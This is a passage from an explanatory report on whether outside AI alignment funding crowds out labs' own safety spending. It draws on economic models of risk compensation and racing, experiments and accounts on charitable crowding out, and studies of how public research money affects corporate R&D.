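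A warning may also lead a rival to speed up its own research. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn those who would defend against it. The warning lets them prepare, but it also reveals something about the lab's progress, and a rival may respond by bringing forward its next research investment. Paying labs to report more can increase both the number of warnings and the chance that each one speeds up the rival. Adding a confidential channel alongside the public one can make the rival less likely to respond to each warning. These results concern warnings that a lab chooses to give about its own models. A public accident may reveal less about how far ahead a lab is.

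### Safer technology and riskier choices

A lab can undo the benefit of outside research without changing its alignment budget, by building or releasing more dangerous systems than it otherwise would. Economists call this risk compensation. The standard example is Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) separates it from crowding out with a model in which the lab does no safety work, so outside research has no lab spending to displace.

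Outsiders do an amount *S* of safety work, and the lab then chooses the capability *C* of the system it deploys. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. If catastrophe is avoided, the lab gets *C* + *k*, where *k* measures how much better the lab considers life without AI than catastrophe. If *S* is larger than *k*, the lab does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*.

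If *k* is 50 and *S* is 100, the lab chooses a capability of 50, and the chance of survival is 61%. If outsiders then double their safety work to 200, the lab triples capability to 150, and the chance of survival falls to 47%. If *k* is zero, the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work outsiders do, because the lab raises capability enough to cancel the benefit. More safety work raises the chance of survival only if *k* is negative, meaning that the lab considers life without AI even worse than the catastrophe.

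These results assume that more capability is always worth having. If the lab in the example had no use for capability above 150, doubling safety work again, to 400, would raise the chance of survival to 69%. Trammell compares this to aircraft, which were once so dangerous that hardly anyone would fly. Early safety improvements probably led to more crashes because they got more people to fly. Once people were flying about as much and as fast as was useful, further improvements made each flight much safer. A commenter doubted that AI labs are holding back much now. If they aren't, they have little room to respond to safety improvements by holding back less. Trammell largely agreed but thought this had a good chance of changing as systems became more dangerous.

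Competition gives labs another reason to use safety gains for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a model by Trager and four colleagues in which companies choose between safety and performance while competing to win a market. After a breakthrough in alignment, each company can offer the same performance more safely, or take the same risk as before with a stronger system. Competition can push them towards the stronger system until the whole safety benefit is gone. But if the companies have already reached the point where more performance is prohibitively expensive, the breakthrough makes everyone safer. Oddly, small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are probably already near that point.

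In the same model, a safety breakthrough can increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It happens only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found a similar pattern in a race between states. When the competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of making those technologies safer.

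*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing labs. Each puts a fixed 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses what share to put into capability research. More safety effort can lower the risk in this model, but the labs race just as fast because the reward for arriving early is unchanged. In an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, requiring every lab to put 25% of its computing power into safety would lower the chance only to about 54%, while a common limit on the speed of capability research would lower it to 4%.

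Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what happens when computing power itself gets cheaper. Developers divide the computing power they buy between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and its safety determines the odds that it avoids a disaster, which would hurt everyone. Apart from constant multipliers,

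performance = (performance compute)^β

safety = (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to extra computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. With identical developers, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Suppose a price cut leads a developer to double the computing power it uses for both safety and performance. That multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19% when θ is 0.5 but fall by 16% when θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found this condition by solving the model for many sets of values, so it is a strong regularity, not a proved theorem.

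In the model, cheaper computing power lowers the cost of both safety and performance. This is closer to a grant of computing credits that a lab can use for anything, or to money that outside research has saved the lab, than to a free alignment method, which would lower only the cost of safety.

Faster progress in safety can also make labs more cautious. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that the firms do not control. When either firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can race or keep pace with safety, and keeping pace is worthwhile only if the rival does too. Faster safety progress makes keeping pace more attractive, because a firm that stays within the safe level can then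 develop more quickly and has less to gain from racing.

Suppose, for instance, that a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2, that its rival's progress would shrink it at a rate of 1, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, mutual pacing is an equilibrium only if the disaster rate is at least 0.5, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium when the rate exceeds 1. If safety advances at 0.8 of the maximum speed, those thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A disaster rate of 0.45 would therefore lead to racing when safety advances at half the maximum speed and to pacing when it advances at 0.8.

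Outside research has opposite effects in these models because in Trammell's it makes a reckless system less dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it also means that a lab loses less by waiting. A funder could reasonably hope for the second effect from research that labs expect to keep producing results in the near future. Even then, if the danger rises steadily with the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety progress comes to the firms' top speed. If safety is already far behind, the leading firm races regardless.

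### Where freed money goes

The forum essay's claim that outside research frees money for racing assumes that labs have a limited amount to spend. A lab that can raise as much as it can profitably use already funds every capability project that pays for itself. If outside research saves it $40 million, no further project becomes worthwhile, so the saving goes to shareholders or the lab raises less from investors.

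In Tsoy's model of AI suppliers and their customers, as a supplier does more safety training, each customer firm cuts its own by the amount that the supplier's work replaces, until the firm does none. The firm's saving becomes profit, and the supplier takes part of it through a higher access fee. The overall level of safety stays the same until the firm's own spending reaches zero. A free safety dataset from a philanthropist could have much the same effect, with the savings divided between the firms and their supplier.

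Limited budgets are more plausible for computing power, which labs cannot expand at will. Gan's earlier model of compute allocation suggests that how a lab uses freed capacity matters for safety. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research adds to safety knowledge. Moving it from capability research adds more, because this also delays the most advanced systems, leaving more time to learn. By the same logic, a lab that takes computing power away from safety research loses more safety knowledge if it uses that power to speed up capability research than if it serves more customers.

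A lab may also move some of the freed money to other safety work. Suppose a lab splits a fixed budget of $300 million equally between interpretability, another area of alignment and capabilities, and the value of each is 20 times the square root of the total spent on it. If outsiders add $40 million of interpretability research, the lab cuts its own interpretability spending by about $27 million and divides the saving equally between the other two areas. The crowd-out rate is 0.67 for interpretability but only 0.33 for alignment as a whole, so a study that tracked only interpretability would overstate the fall in the lab's alignment spending.

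The result changes if the lab is much larger. Suppose it still spends $100 million on each area of alignment but $10 billion on capabilities, with returns that fall in the same way. About $39 million, almost all of the saving, now goes to capabilities, and the crowd-out rate for alignment is 0.98. The outside money adds very little alignment research, but it also hardly speeds up the race, because capability spending rises by only 0.4%. The forum essay also describes this side effect as minor while safety budgets remain small. In Gan's scenario of racing labs, moving one percentage point of a lab's computing power into capability research makes the most advanced systems arrive about three days sooner.

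Outside safety research could affect a lab more through investors than through the money it saves the lab. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) describes how AI that seems safe could attract more funding and so become dangerous sooner. The new funding need not depend on how much labs had been spending on safety. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum essay, argues that investors may also prefer labs that put more of their money into capabilities. If so, a lab that saved money on alignment would be under pressure not to spend it on other safety work. Neither work gives evidence of how investors have responded to safety research.

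Redwood Research gives a reason to expect some of the money to return to safety. If a developer shares the funder's concerns but has to keep up with competitors, and each gain in capability is worth less to it than the last, then becoming stronger lets it give up more speed for safety. The simplest lab model leaves out this income effect, which applies only to labs that value safety for its own sake.

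Even savings at such a lab may not make the world safer, because rivals respond. Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computing power for one developer often reduced overall safety when that developer was only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors. They treated a developer as more safety-conscious if it believed that safety was harder to achieve. Helping a much more safety-conscious developer was typically better than helping its rivals. A very large subsidy to any one developer could make disaster extremely unlikely, because its competitors could no longer keep up and it could concentrate on safety. The savings from a published alignment method don't have this effect, because every lab can use the method and none gains a lead from it.

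## Controlled experiments and charity accounts

The models so far don't determine the crowd-out rate, but economists have spent decades measuring it in charitable giving. In controlled experiments, they give people real money, force them to put part of it into a shared cause, and measure how much less they then give voluntarily. In studies of charities' accounts, they track how private donations changed when charities received government money. The experiments usually find heavy crowding out, while most studies of accounts find little or none.

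### A game with a forced contribution

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) put 108 economics students into groups of three. In each round a student had seven tokens and chose how many to put into a group fund, without knowing what the other two were choosing. A table showed what each combination paid. The only Nash equilibrium was for each student to put in three tokens, which earned each of them 61 cents. If all three put in six, each earned $1.09, the most they could get by acting alike. But a student whose partners had each put in six could earn $2.10 by putting in nothing.

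For some of the groups, Andreoni moved two tokens from every student into the fund before anyone chose. The payoffs stayed the same, so a student who wanted to contribute three tokens could add just one more. The theory therefore predicted that voluntary giving would fall from three tokens to one, a crowd-out rate of 1. To give that prediction its best chance, Andreoni designed the game without a real charity that students might feel sympathy for, and nobody could see what anyone else had given.

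The students played 20 rounds and changed partners after every four. Without the tax, they contributed 2.78 tokens on average. With it, they gave 1.35 voluntarily on top of the two tokens taxed, for a total of 3.35. The tax therefore displaced 1.43 tokens of voluntary giving, or about 0.72 for each token taxed. In the last round with each set of partners, when students could no longer hope to encourage the others by being generous, it displaced 0.84 for each token taxed.

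The rules of the game might partly explain why crowding out was below 1. Taxed students had to contribute at least two tokens in total, whereas about 16% of the untaxed choices were zero or one. But the tax also made students more likely to contribute more than the equilibrium amount. They contributed four or more tokens in 39% of choices with the tax and 26% without it, which the two-token minimum cannot easily explain. Andreoni ran two more versions of the game to check whether students were reacting to the size or layout of the payoff table. Average contributions were 3.35 and 3.50, close to those in the original taxed game.

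Andreoni thought the results fitted warm-glow giving, but he also suggested another explanation. The tax guaranteed that each student's partners would contribute at least two tokens, so a generous student ran less risk of being exploited. If that was the reason, the result applies poorly to alignment grants, because a grant to a university doesn't commit a rival lab to anything and so gives a generous lab no such protection.

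The students also paid for the forced contribution themselves, while labs pay almost nothing towards outside grants. If a stranger had supplied the same six tokens without taking any from the students, the theory, applied to Andreoni's payoff table, predicts that the group's equilibrium giving would fall from nine tokens to four, a crowding-out rate of 0.83 instead of 1.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues summarise later experiments, which found a wide range of crowding-out rates. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann repeated Andreoni's experiment and found complete crowding out. Gronberg and colleagues found a rate of 0.90. Bolton and Katok found a rate of 0.74 in an experiment where people divided money with another person instead of paying into a fund.

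### Whose money it seems to be

How an experimenter describes the money can affect giving more than the amounts do. In *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* (Eckel, Grossman and Johnston, 2005), each subject picked a real charity from a list. Some subjects started with $18 and their charity with $2, while others started with $15 and their charity with $5. All could then give more. Someone who cared only about the final split would give $3 less in the second case.

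When Eckel and colleagues told subjects only how much they and the charity started with, crowding out was close to zero. When they said that each subject had been given $20 and that a tax had moved part of it to the charity, crowding out was nearly 100%, even though the payoffs were identical. Subjects seem to have subtracted the charity's starting money from their own gift only when they thought of it as money they had already given.

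Alignment funding more closely resembles the description without a tax, because a philanthropist's grant was never the lab's money. That might suggest very little crowding out, but a company deciding whether to pay for research has more reason than a student with $18 to look past the description and consider what it will get for its money.

### Crowding out at different levels of giving

If people give partly for the warm glow, crowding out should weaken as others give more. To test this, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues worked with the American Red Cross to pair each of 85 undergraduates with a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum for books for the child, and the student could add to it from an endowment of $40 or $46. Nobody else was buying books for these children, so the student controlled the final total. Each student made six such decisions, and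 the experimenters carried out one, chosen at random.

In one comparison, the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 while the student's endowment fell from $46 to $40, as if a $6 tax had paid for the increase. In another, the gift rose from $28 to $34 with the same loss of endowment. The students also faced each of the four gifts with $40 to spend, which shows how they responded when the extra money cost them nothing. After an adjustment for students who gave nothing or everything, the crowd-out rates were:

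| Level of outside giving | Student pays for the increase | Someone else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| High | 0.82 | 0.42 |

Crowd-out rates are lower when someone else pays because of the income effect, which a profit-seeking lab lacks. The column where the student pays may therefore be the better guide to a lab's behaviour, even though labs do not pay for outside grants.

The evidence that crowding out weakens is reasonably good but not conclusive. If there were no real decline, a drop as large as the one in the first column would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and a drop as large as the one in the second column about 1% of the time.

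Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also show that we can infer little about donors' motives from a single crowd-out rate. A rate of 0.8 when others give $10 could come from a donor who cares mainly about the child or from one who cares only about the act of giving. The two donors would respond very differently if others gave $60.

### Charities that ask for less

Real charities hold events, send letters and pay professional fundraisers to attract donations, and they may do less of this after winning a grant. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) tried to separate this effect from any change in donors' own generosity. They used the tax returns of 8,062 US charities from 1985 to 2002, including shelters, food banks and other social services. On average, these charities received about $787,000 a year in donations and $905,000 in government grants, and spent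 $91,000 on fundraising.

A simple comparison suggests that donations rise by 2.5 cents for each dollar of grants. But a disaster that leaves many people homeless increases both grants and donations, which can hide any crowding out. Andreoni and Payne therefore used an instrument, a variable that changes grants without directly affecting donations. They chose the seniority of a state's members of Congress, who can influence where federal money goes. With this correction, each dollar of grants reduced donations by about 76 cents.

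Reduced fundraising accounted for all of the fall in donations. Charities spent about 14 cents less on fundraising for each dollar of grants they received. Each dollar of fundraising normally brought in $5.64, so the cutback cost them about 80 cents in donations, slightly more than the total fall. Donors responded directly to the grants by giving about 4 cents more, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

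The figure of 76 cents is uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 18 cents to $1.34, and adding environmental or youth charities to the sample raises the estimate above $1.20. The instrument's effect is also odd, since charities in states with more senior representatives received smaller grants. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior members of Congress may steer money directly to individuals or government programmes instead. The share of the fall explained by fundraising is steadier, remaining at least 80% when they dropped one type of charity at a time.

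*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) found that crowding out was close to 100% among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, and that reduced fundraising explained 64% of it. People who gave directly gave more after a charity received a government grant. The fall in individual giving came entirely from events such as gala dinners.

Something similar could happen in alignment research. An independent group with a large philanthropic grant may stop asking labs for money or computing credits. Inside a lab, an alignment team may argue less hard for a bigger budget if outsiders are already covering one of its topics. In both cases, lab spending would fall without any executive deciding that outside research was a good substitute. No study has checked whether this happens, but it would be easy to miss in a study of executives' decisions alone.

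### Church charity and the New Deal

Andreoni and Payne measured donations to charities that received grants themselves. Most outside money for alignment goes to researchers who do not work for a lab, so a closer comparison is a charity whose work the government partly takes over. Gruber and Hungerman (2005) studied such a case in *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression*. American churches were major providers of social services until the 1930s, when President Roosevelt's New Deal greatly expanded public relief.

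Gruber and Hungerman collected yearbook data for 1929 to 1939 from six large Protestant denominations, which had more than a fifth of the country's churches. They compared states over time, and their instrument for relief spending was the number of months a state's representatives had served on the House Appropriations Committee. States with longer-serving members received more relief money. When the committee's chairman, James Buchanan of Texas, died unexpectedly in 1937, relief spending in Texas fell by 15% the following year, compared with an average fall of 2.5% elsewhere.

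For each dollar of relief spending per person, the churches spent 5.7 cents less per member on charity. About half of Americans belonged to a church, so if other denominations behaved the same way, each New Deal dollar displaced about 2.9 cents of church charity. That crowd-out rate is very low, but it could not have gone much above 0.1, because church charity before the New Deal came to less than ten cents for each dollar the government would later spend. The displaced charity was about 30% of what the churches had been spending, enough to explain the whole decline in their charity after 1933.

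The same arithmetic applies to labs. If outsiders add $1 billion of alignment research and labs had planned to spend $100 million, the crowd-out rate cannot exceed 0.1, even if every lab closes its alignment team. A low rate is enough for a funder who only wants more research in total, but not for one who also wants labs to keep their own experts.

The estimate is probably a lower bound, because the churches' accounts combine local relief with foreign missions, which the New Deal gave them no reason to cut. The result is also fairly robust. A different instrument, based on state constitutional limits on borrowing, gave a somewhat larger effect. The timing fits too, since church giving per member stayed fairly flat from 1929 until 1933 and then dropped sharply as the New Deal began.

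Churches have also spent more when the government spent less. Gruber and Hungerman describe an earlier study by Hungerman, which found that one denomination's churches spent 20 to 38 cents more for each dollar the US government saved by cutting welfare for immigrants in the 1990s. Crowding out can also vary with local conditions. Hungerman found that after a court ruling expanded a federal benefit programme in 1991, United Methodist churches cut their charity almost entirely in relatively homogeneous communities, but there was only modest evidence of cuts in racially diverse ones. An average across all the churches would hide that difference, just as an average across labs could hide that one lab cut its budget heavily while several did not respond.

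### Grants as signals of quality

A grant can also attract donations by showing that someone has examined a charity and approved of it. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, looked for this effect in the tax returns of a large set of nonprofits, tracking the same organisations over time. Government grants increased private donations, and the increase was larger for younger charities. This is consistent with grants acting as signals, because donors know less about a new charity and so learn more from the government's decision to fund it.

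A study of UK lottery grants by Andreoni, Payne and Smith reached a similar conclusion. As Andreoni describes it, they examined over 5,000 applications made between 2002 and 2005 for grants of more than £60,000. A panel scored the applications, but two charities with similar scores could get different decisions. The researchers compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants changed. Grants seemed to bring in other money, most clearly for charities with incomes below £1 million, and the benefit seemed to last well beyond the year of the award. Applicants usually wanted the money for a distinct new activity, so donors may have had something new to support.

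Labs need such signals less than ordinary donors do because they employ people who can judge alignment research. A grant might still draw a lab's attention to a new group or to a field it knows little about, such as complexity theory. The lab could then fund the group or hire from it. But the signal would give the lab little reason to expand its existing in-house research.

Heutel also tested for crowding out in the opposite direction, where private donations reduce government grants, and found no evidence of it. The result may not hold everywhere, since De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking's *Crowding-out or crowding-in* cites studies of US higher education in which private gifts did reduce public subsidies. If alignment funders similarly avoided topics that labs already cover, this could be mistaken for labs cutting back.

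### Why the two kinds of study disagree

*Government support and charitable donations* (de Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the published estimates and found that about two-thirds showed crowding out and one-third crowding in, but the results differed greatly by method. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced private donations by an average of 64 cents, and de Wit and colleagues give a 95% range of 58 to 70 cents. In other studies, it increased donations by an average of 6 cents. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* likewise concludes that there is little evidence of crowding out.

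Part of the gap comes from where governments send their money. Needy and popular causes attract both grants and donations, which makes grants appear to increase giving. Correcting for this has moved several estimates towards crowding out. Andreoni and Payne's estimate went from a rise of 2.5 cents to a fall of 76 cents, and an earlier one by Payne went from no crowding out to about 50%. Among the churches, the estimated cut per member grew from 2.3 cents to 5.7 cents. An average that includes many uncorrected studies is therefore likely to understate crowding out. But the UK lottery study also corrected for this, by comparing applicants with similar scores, and still found signs of crowding in.

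What donors know about outside funding also explains part of the difference. A subject in an experiment knows how much has gone to the cause, and often that it came from a tax. Real donors know very little about the government funding that charities receive, as de Wit and colleagues point out. This fits Andreoni and Payne's finding that donors hardly reacted to grants, while the charities, which knew about them, cut their fundraising. Their figure of 76 cents is close to the experimental average of 64, but the two have different causes. In the experiments people gave less because they saw the outside money, whereas in the tax returns charities asked for less. Experiments have no fundraisers, so a like-for-like comparison would leave out the fundraising effect, and the gap between the two kinds of study would then be wider.

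Experiments also involve only a few contributors, which De Wit and colleagues argue strengthens crowding out. In the formula for pure altruists, more contributors meant more crowding out, but that formula leaves out warm glow. In a group of three, each person's gift visibly changes the total. When millions of people support a charity, one more gift changes almost nothing, so those who still give do it mostly for the warm glow, which outside money doesn't reduce.

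De Wit and Bekkers found that studies of subsidies to charities were less likely to show crowding out than studies of the government's own direct spending. Many researchers had argued the opposite, but the finding is consistent with the contrast between the lottery grants and the New Deal. A subsidy may help a charity attract donors, while a government service can make the charity's own work unnecessary. Outside alignment research resembles the government service when it answers a question that a lab was about to pay its own staff to answer.

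### From donors to labs

Only a handful of companies do frontier alignment work. Their researchers read the papers that outside money pays for, and some labs help to fund the same programmes. Labs are closer to the subjects of an experiment than to the donors in the tax returns, both in number and in how much they know about outside funding. The near-zero average crowd-out in charity accounts depends partly on donors not noticing government money, so it is a poor guide to what labs will do.

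Labs also lack some of the motives that keep people giving regardless of what others do. De Wit and colleagues list habit, guilt and a sense of duty among these motives, and a company under pressure to earn a profit is likely to feel them less. It may care about its reputation, another motive on their list, but it can sometimes protect that for less money than research would cost.

Outside funding crowds out less of a lab's own spending when the lab benefits privately from doing the research. In the experiment with children's books, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated that, for the average participant, warm glow made up only about 3% of the combined weight on warm glow and the child's benefit. A lab that gets a more useful model and a more skilled team from its alignment research may put far more weight than that on doing the work itself. For such research, the experimental crowd-out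 rates of 0.82 to 0.97 are probably too high. They are a better guide to work such as a published safety test that any lab can run and that brings little private benefit to the lab that wrote it.

Most of these experiments could not have detected the kind of crowding in that seems most plausible for labs, in which an outside discovery makes a lab's next experiment more productive. A foundation's gift of books does not make a student's next dollar buy more books. The nearest equivalent in charity is a project with a large fixed cost, such as a new building. If no single donor can pay for it, each may give nothing for fear that the others won't contribute. Andreoni explains that a large early grant can remove that fear, and that fundraisers often raise about 30% of the money privately before they announce a campaign. An early grant might likewise attract lab money to a testing facility too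 expensive for any one lab, but not to a method that one lab could easily afford to develop alone, because that lab was holding back only in the hope that someone else would pay.

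## How company research responds to public research money

Companies are a better comparison for labs than donors are, because companies pay for research mainly to use it. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) matched 800,000 papers by corporate scientists with the patents that cited them. Firms did more research when it fed into their own inventions and less when rivals used it. Labs weigh the same two considerations when deciding how much alignment research to do.

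Economists have asked since the 1950s whether government research money displaces company money. In recent natural experiments, it has mostly increased company spending on research, but the effect depends on what the public money produces. In the most detailed study of US firms, a larger supply of trained scientists led companies to do more research, while inventions that universities had already worked out led them to do less.

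### How public money changes a research budget

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviews the early evidence and sets out a simple model of how a firm decides what to spend on research and development (R&D). The firm ranks its projects by expected return. It funds the best ones from profits, then borrows or sells shares to fund more, with each further dollar costing more to raise. It stops when the next project would return less than the money costs.

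A grant lowers a firm's cost of funding, and its effect on research spending depends on how easily the firm could already raise money. If the firm has a fixed research budget and can't raise more, its research spending grows by the full grant and *c* is 0. If it can raise more, but at a rising cost, it gives up some of its most expensive funding, so its research spending grows by less than the grant and *c* is between 0 and 1. A firm that can raise any amount at a constant cost was already paying for every worthwhile project, so the grant replaces its own money and *c* is 1, as in the simplest lab model, unless investors take the award as a good sign and offer the firm cheaper money.

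Research that the government pays for elsewhere changes the returns on a firm's own research. It can raise them by producing new techniques and newly trained scientists, or lower them if a rival with a government contract reaches the market first.

How a whole industry responds also depends on how many researchers are available. In a model by David and Hall, crowding in is more likely when the government's share of all research is small, when the supply of researchers can grow quickly, and when returns fall only slowly as spending rises. It is also more likely when public money comes as grants rather than contracts for something the government wants to buy. Alignment funders mostly give grants, which favours crowding in, but the scarcity of experienced alignment researchers makes crowding out more likely.

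### Governments fund what firms already favour

The effect of public money on company research is hard to measure, mainly because promising fields attract both public and company money. When biologists learned to splice genes, governments and drug companies both had good reason to spend more on genetics. A researcher who simply compared their spending would mistake this for crowding in, as would one who compared grants and donations to charities after a disaster had raised both.

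David and colleagues point out that public agencies are under pressure to show successes, so they may pick projects with high expected profits, which firms would have paid for anyway. This makes real crowding out more likely and harder to detect, because public and private money go to the same kinds of projects.

In 1984, Frank Lichtenberg got opposite results from two methods. Across US firms, those with more government research contracts tended to spend more of their own money on research. But when he followed the same firms over time, their own spending tended to fall when their contracts increased. David and colleagues caution that errors in the data may have pushed the second estimate too low, but the first was clearly unreliable.

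Of the 33 sets of results that David and colleagues compared, 11 showed that public money replaced company money on balance. The proportion was much higher among studies of individual firms or parts of firms (9 of 19) than among studies of whole industries or countries (2 of 14). The problem of promising fields probably explains part of this gap, since industries differ greatly in their technological opportunities. Rising pay for scientists may also have inflated the results for whole industries and countries. David and colleagues warn against treating the count as conclusive, because the studies cover different programmes, countries and decades.

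Wallsten found that US grants to small businesses displaced the firms' own research spending almost dollar for dollar, though the spending data covered only 81 observations, all from listed companies. Irwin and Klenow found that US semiconductor firms spent less on research when they joined a consortium with government support, apparently because they no longer had to duplicate each other's work. Labs that pooled their work on a shared safety test might likewise spend less and still learn as much.

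Mansfield and Switzer asked research executives at 25 firms how they responded to changes in government money for energy research. The executives said that an extra public dollar led their firms to spend about 6 cents more of their own money over two years, while a one-dollar cut led them to spend about 44 cents less over three. These answers were not audited accounts. If labs reacted the same way, an outside funder who entered a field and then left would reduce the labs' own spending overall.

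### Defence budgets

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used military budgets to get around the problem that promising fields attract both public and company money. Countries raise these budgets mainly because of wars and threats, not because research in some industry looks more profitable. They compared industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and firms within France. Their instrument was the predicted change in defence research spending for each industry or firm.

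Both sets of data showed crowding in. On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

That result is an elasticity, a ratio of two percentage changes, and the crowd-out rate is a ratio of dollars. To convert one into the other, let *ε* be the elasticity, *L* the private spending and *O* the public spending before the change. Then

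*c* = −*ε* × *L* / *O*

The same elasticity of 0.55 therefore gives very different crowd-out rates, depending on how much companies were already spending:

| Government money | Company money | Rise in company money when government adds $10m | Crowd-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $500m | $27.5m | −2.75 |
| $100m | $100m | $5.5m | −0.55 |
| $100m | $20m | $1.1m | −0.11 |

In the United States, most research money is private, so even a modest percentage increase in it is a large sum. In an earlier version of the study, a 10% increase in public money raised private money by only 4.3%. From that figure, ITIF (2019), a US think tank, calculated that the $70 billion the US government spent on defence research in 2004 would have brought in about the same amount from companies.

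Applying the elasticity to alignment would be a mistake. If outsiders spent $10 million on a topic and labs spent $1 billion, an elasticity of 0.55 would imply that each extra outside dollar brought in $55 from labs, which is hard to believe. The estimate is an average over industries in which governments were already major funders, and nothing suggests that it holds when outside money is a tiny share of the total.

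Much defence funding goes to companies themselves and can pay for equipment and teams that they then use for their own projects. A military build-up usually brings orders for weapons too, so a firm may spend more on research because it expects to sell more. Lichtenberg found in 1987 that government research contracts had no further effect on company research once he accounted for how much the government bought. An alignment grant to a university gives a lab no new equipment or customers. Labs could spend more on alignment research if governments began to buy AI systems only from those that met a demanding safety standard, but the increase would then come from the purchases rather than the grants.

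### Public research outside the firm

Public research done outside companies is closer to what most alignment funders pay for. *From Public Labs to Private Firms* (Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, 2025) studies a French programme that spent billions of euros on clusters of academic research groups. It compares firms that were more and less exposed to the new money, based on how close their work was to that of the funded groups. Each euro of academic research led firms doing similar work to spend an extra €0.81 on research, a crowd-out rate of −0.81.

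In the 2022 version of the study, the quarter of firms most exposed to the programme raised their research effort by 20% compared with the least exposed quarter, mainly because firms paid public research groups to do more work for them. Informal contacts and researchers moving between the two sectors mattered less. Labs could respond in the same way if a grant helped an outside group develop expertise that they then wanted to hire for a project, but a grant would have little effect on lab spending if no lab wanted to commission the group's work.

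Medical research offers a different natural experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder in the field, ranks applications by their review scores and funds them down to a cut-off. The cut-off is partly arbitrary, so some research areas get more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) used these differences to estimate that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more private patents. An NBER summary with the same title, covering the version published in 2019, gives a figure of 2.7 and values those patents at roughly $14 million to $30 million to firms and consumers.

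Azoulay and colleagues found little sign of crowding out, since patenting rose even for inventions that did not cite NIH-funded papers. But they counted patents rather than company budgets, so their result cannot show how much company spending each public dollar displaces. If a public discovery halves the cost of developing a drug, a company can patent more drugs while spending less.

Toole's 1999 study measured research spending in the US pharmaceutical industry across seven classes of medical technology over 15 years. A 10% increase in the stock of public basic research led drug companies to spend about 5% more on research, but only after six to eight years. Alignment research moves faster than drug development, so the delay would probably be shorter for labs. But even if it were three years, a study that covered only the year after a grant would miss the effect.

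### Papers, people and inventions

A university grant normally produces papers, trained scientists and sometimes inventions. Studies that measure only the total effect of public money don't show which of these outputs companies respond to. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) separates them, using data on 3,372 listed US firms from 1986 to 2015 to measure how much of each output was relevant to each firm.

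For knowledge, they counted papers by universities and other non-corporate researchers in the scientific fields where the firm itself had published. For inventions, they counted university patents in the technology classes where the firm held patents. For people, they used a language model to find doctoral dissertations that resembled the firm's patents. For example, a 2000 dissertation on chip wiring closely matched patents held by the company Lattice, which hired the dissertation's author the following year.

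To deal with the problem of promising fields, Arora and colleagues used changes in the membership of the congressional subcommittees that draft research agencies' budgets. These budgets tend to be larger when a subcommittee's seats are split more evenly between the two parties and when it has more Democrats. Because agencies favour different fields and firms depend on different fields, a change in membership gives some firms more relevant public science than others, for reasons that have little to do with technology.

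This correction reversed one of the main results. In a simple comparison, when more university patents were relevant to a firm's work, the firm also had slightly more patents of its own. With the correction, more university patents led to fewer company patents. The estimates below show how 10% more of each kind of public science affects an average firm, with the other two held constant.

| Effect on the firm's | 10% more papers | 10% more dissertations | 10% more university patents |
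|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | +0.2% | +3.5% | −2.6% |
| Scientific publications | −0.1% | +1.5% | −1.7% |
| Leading scientists employed | +0.2% | +0.6% | −0.4% |
| Research spending | +0.1% | +2.2% | −2.0% |

The estimated effects of papers are too small to distinguish from zero, except for a very small effect on the number of scientists. Dissertations and university patents have much clearer effects. Arora and colleagues report far larger headline figures, such as a 51% fall in company patents, because those figures are for an increase in university patents that would nearly triple the average firm's exposure to them.

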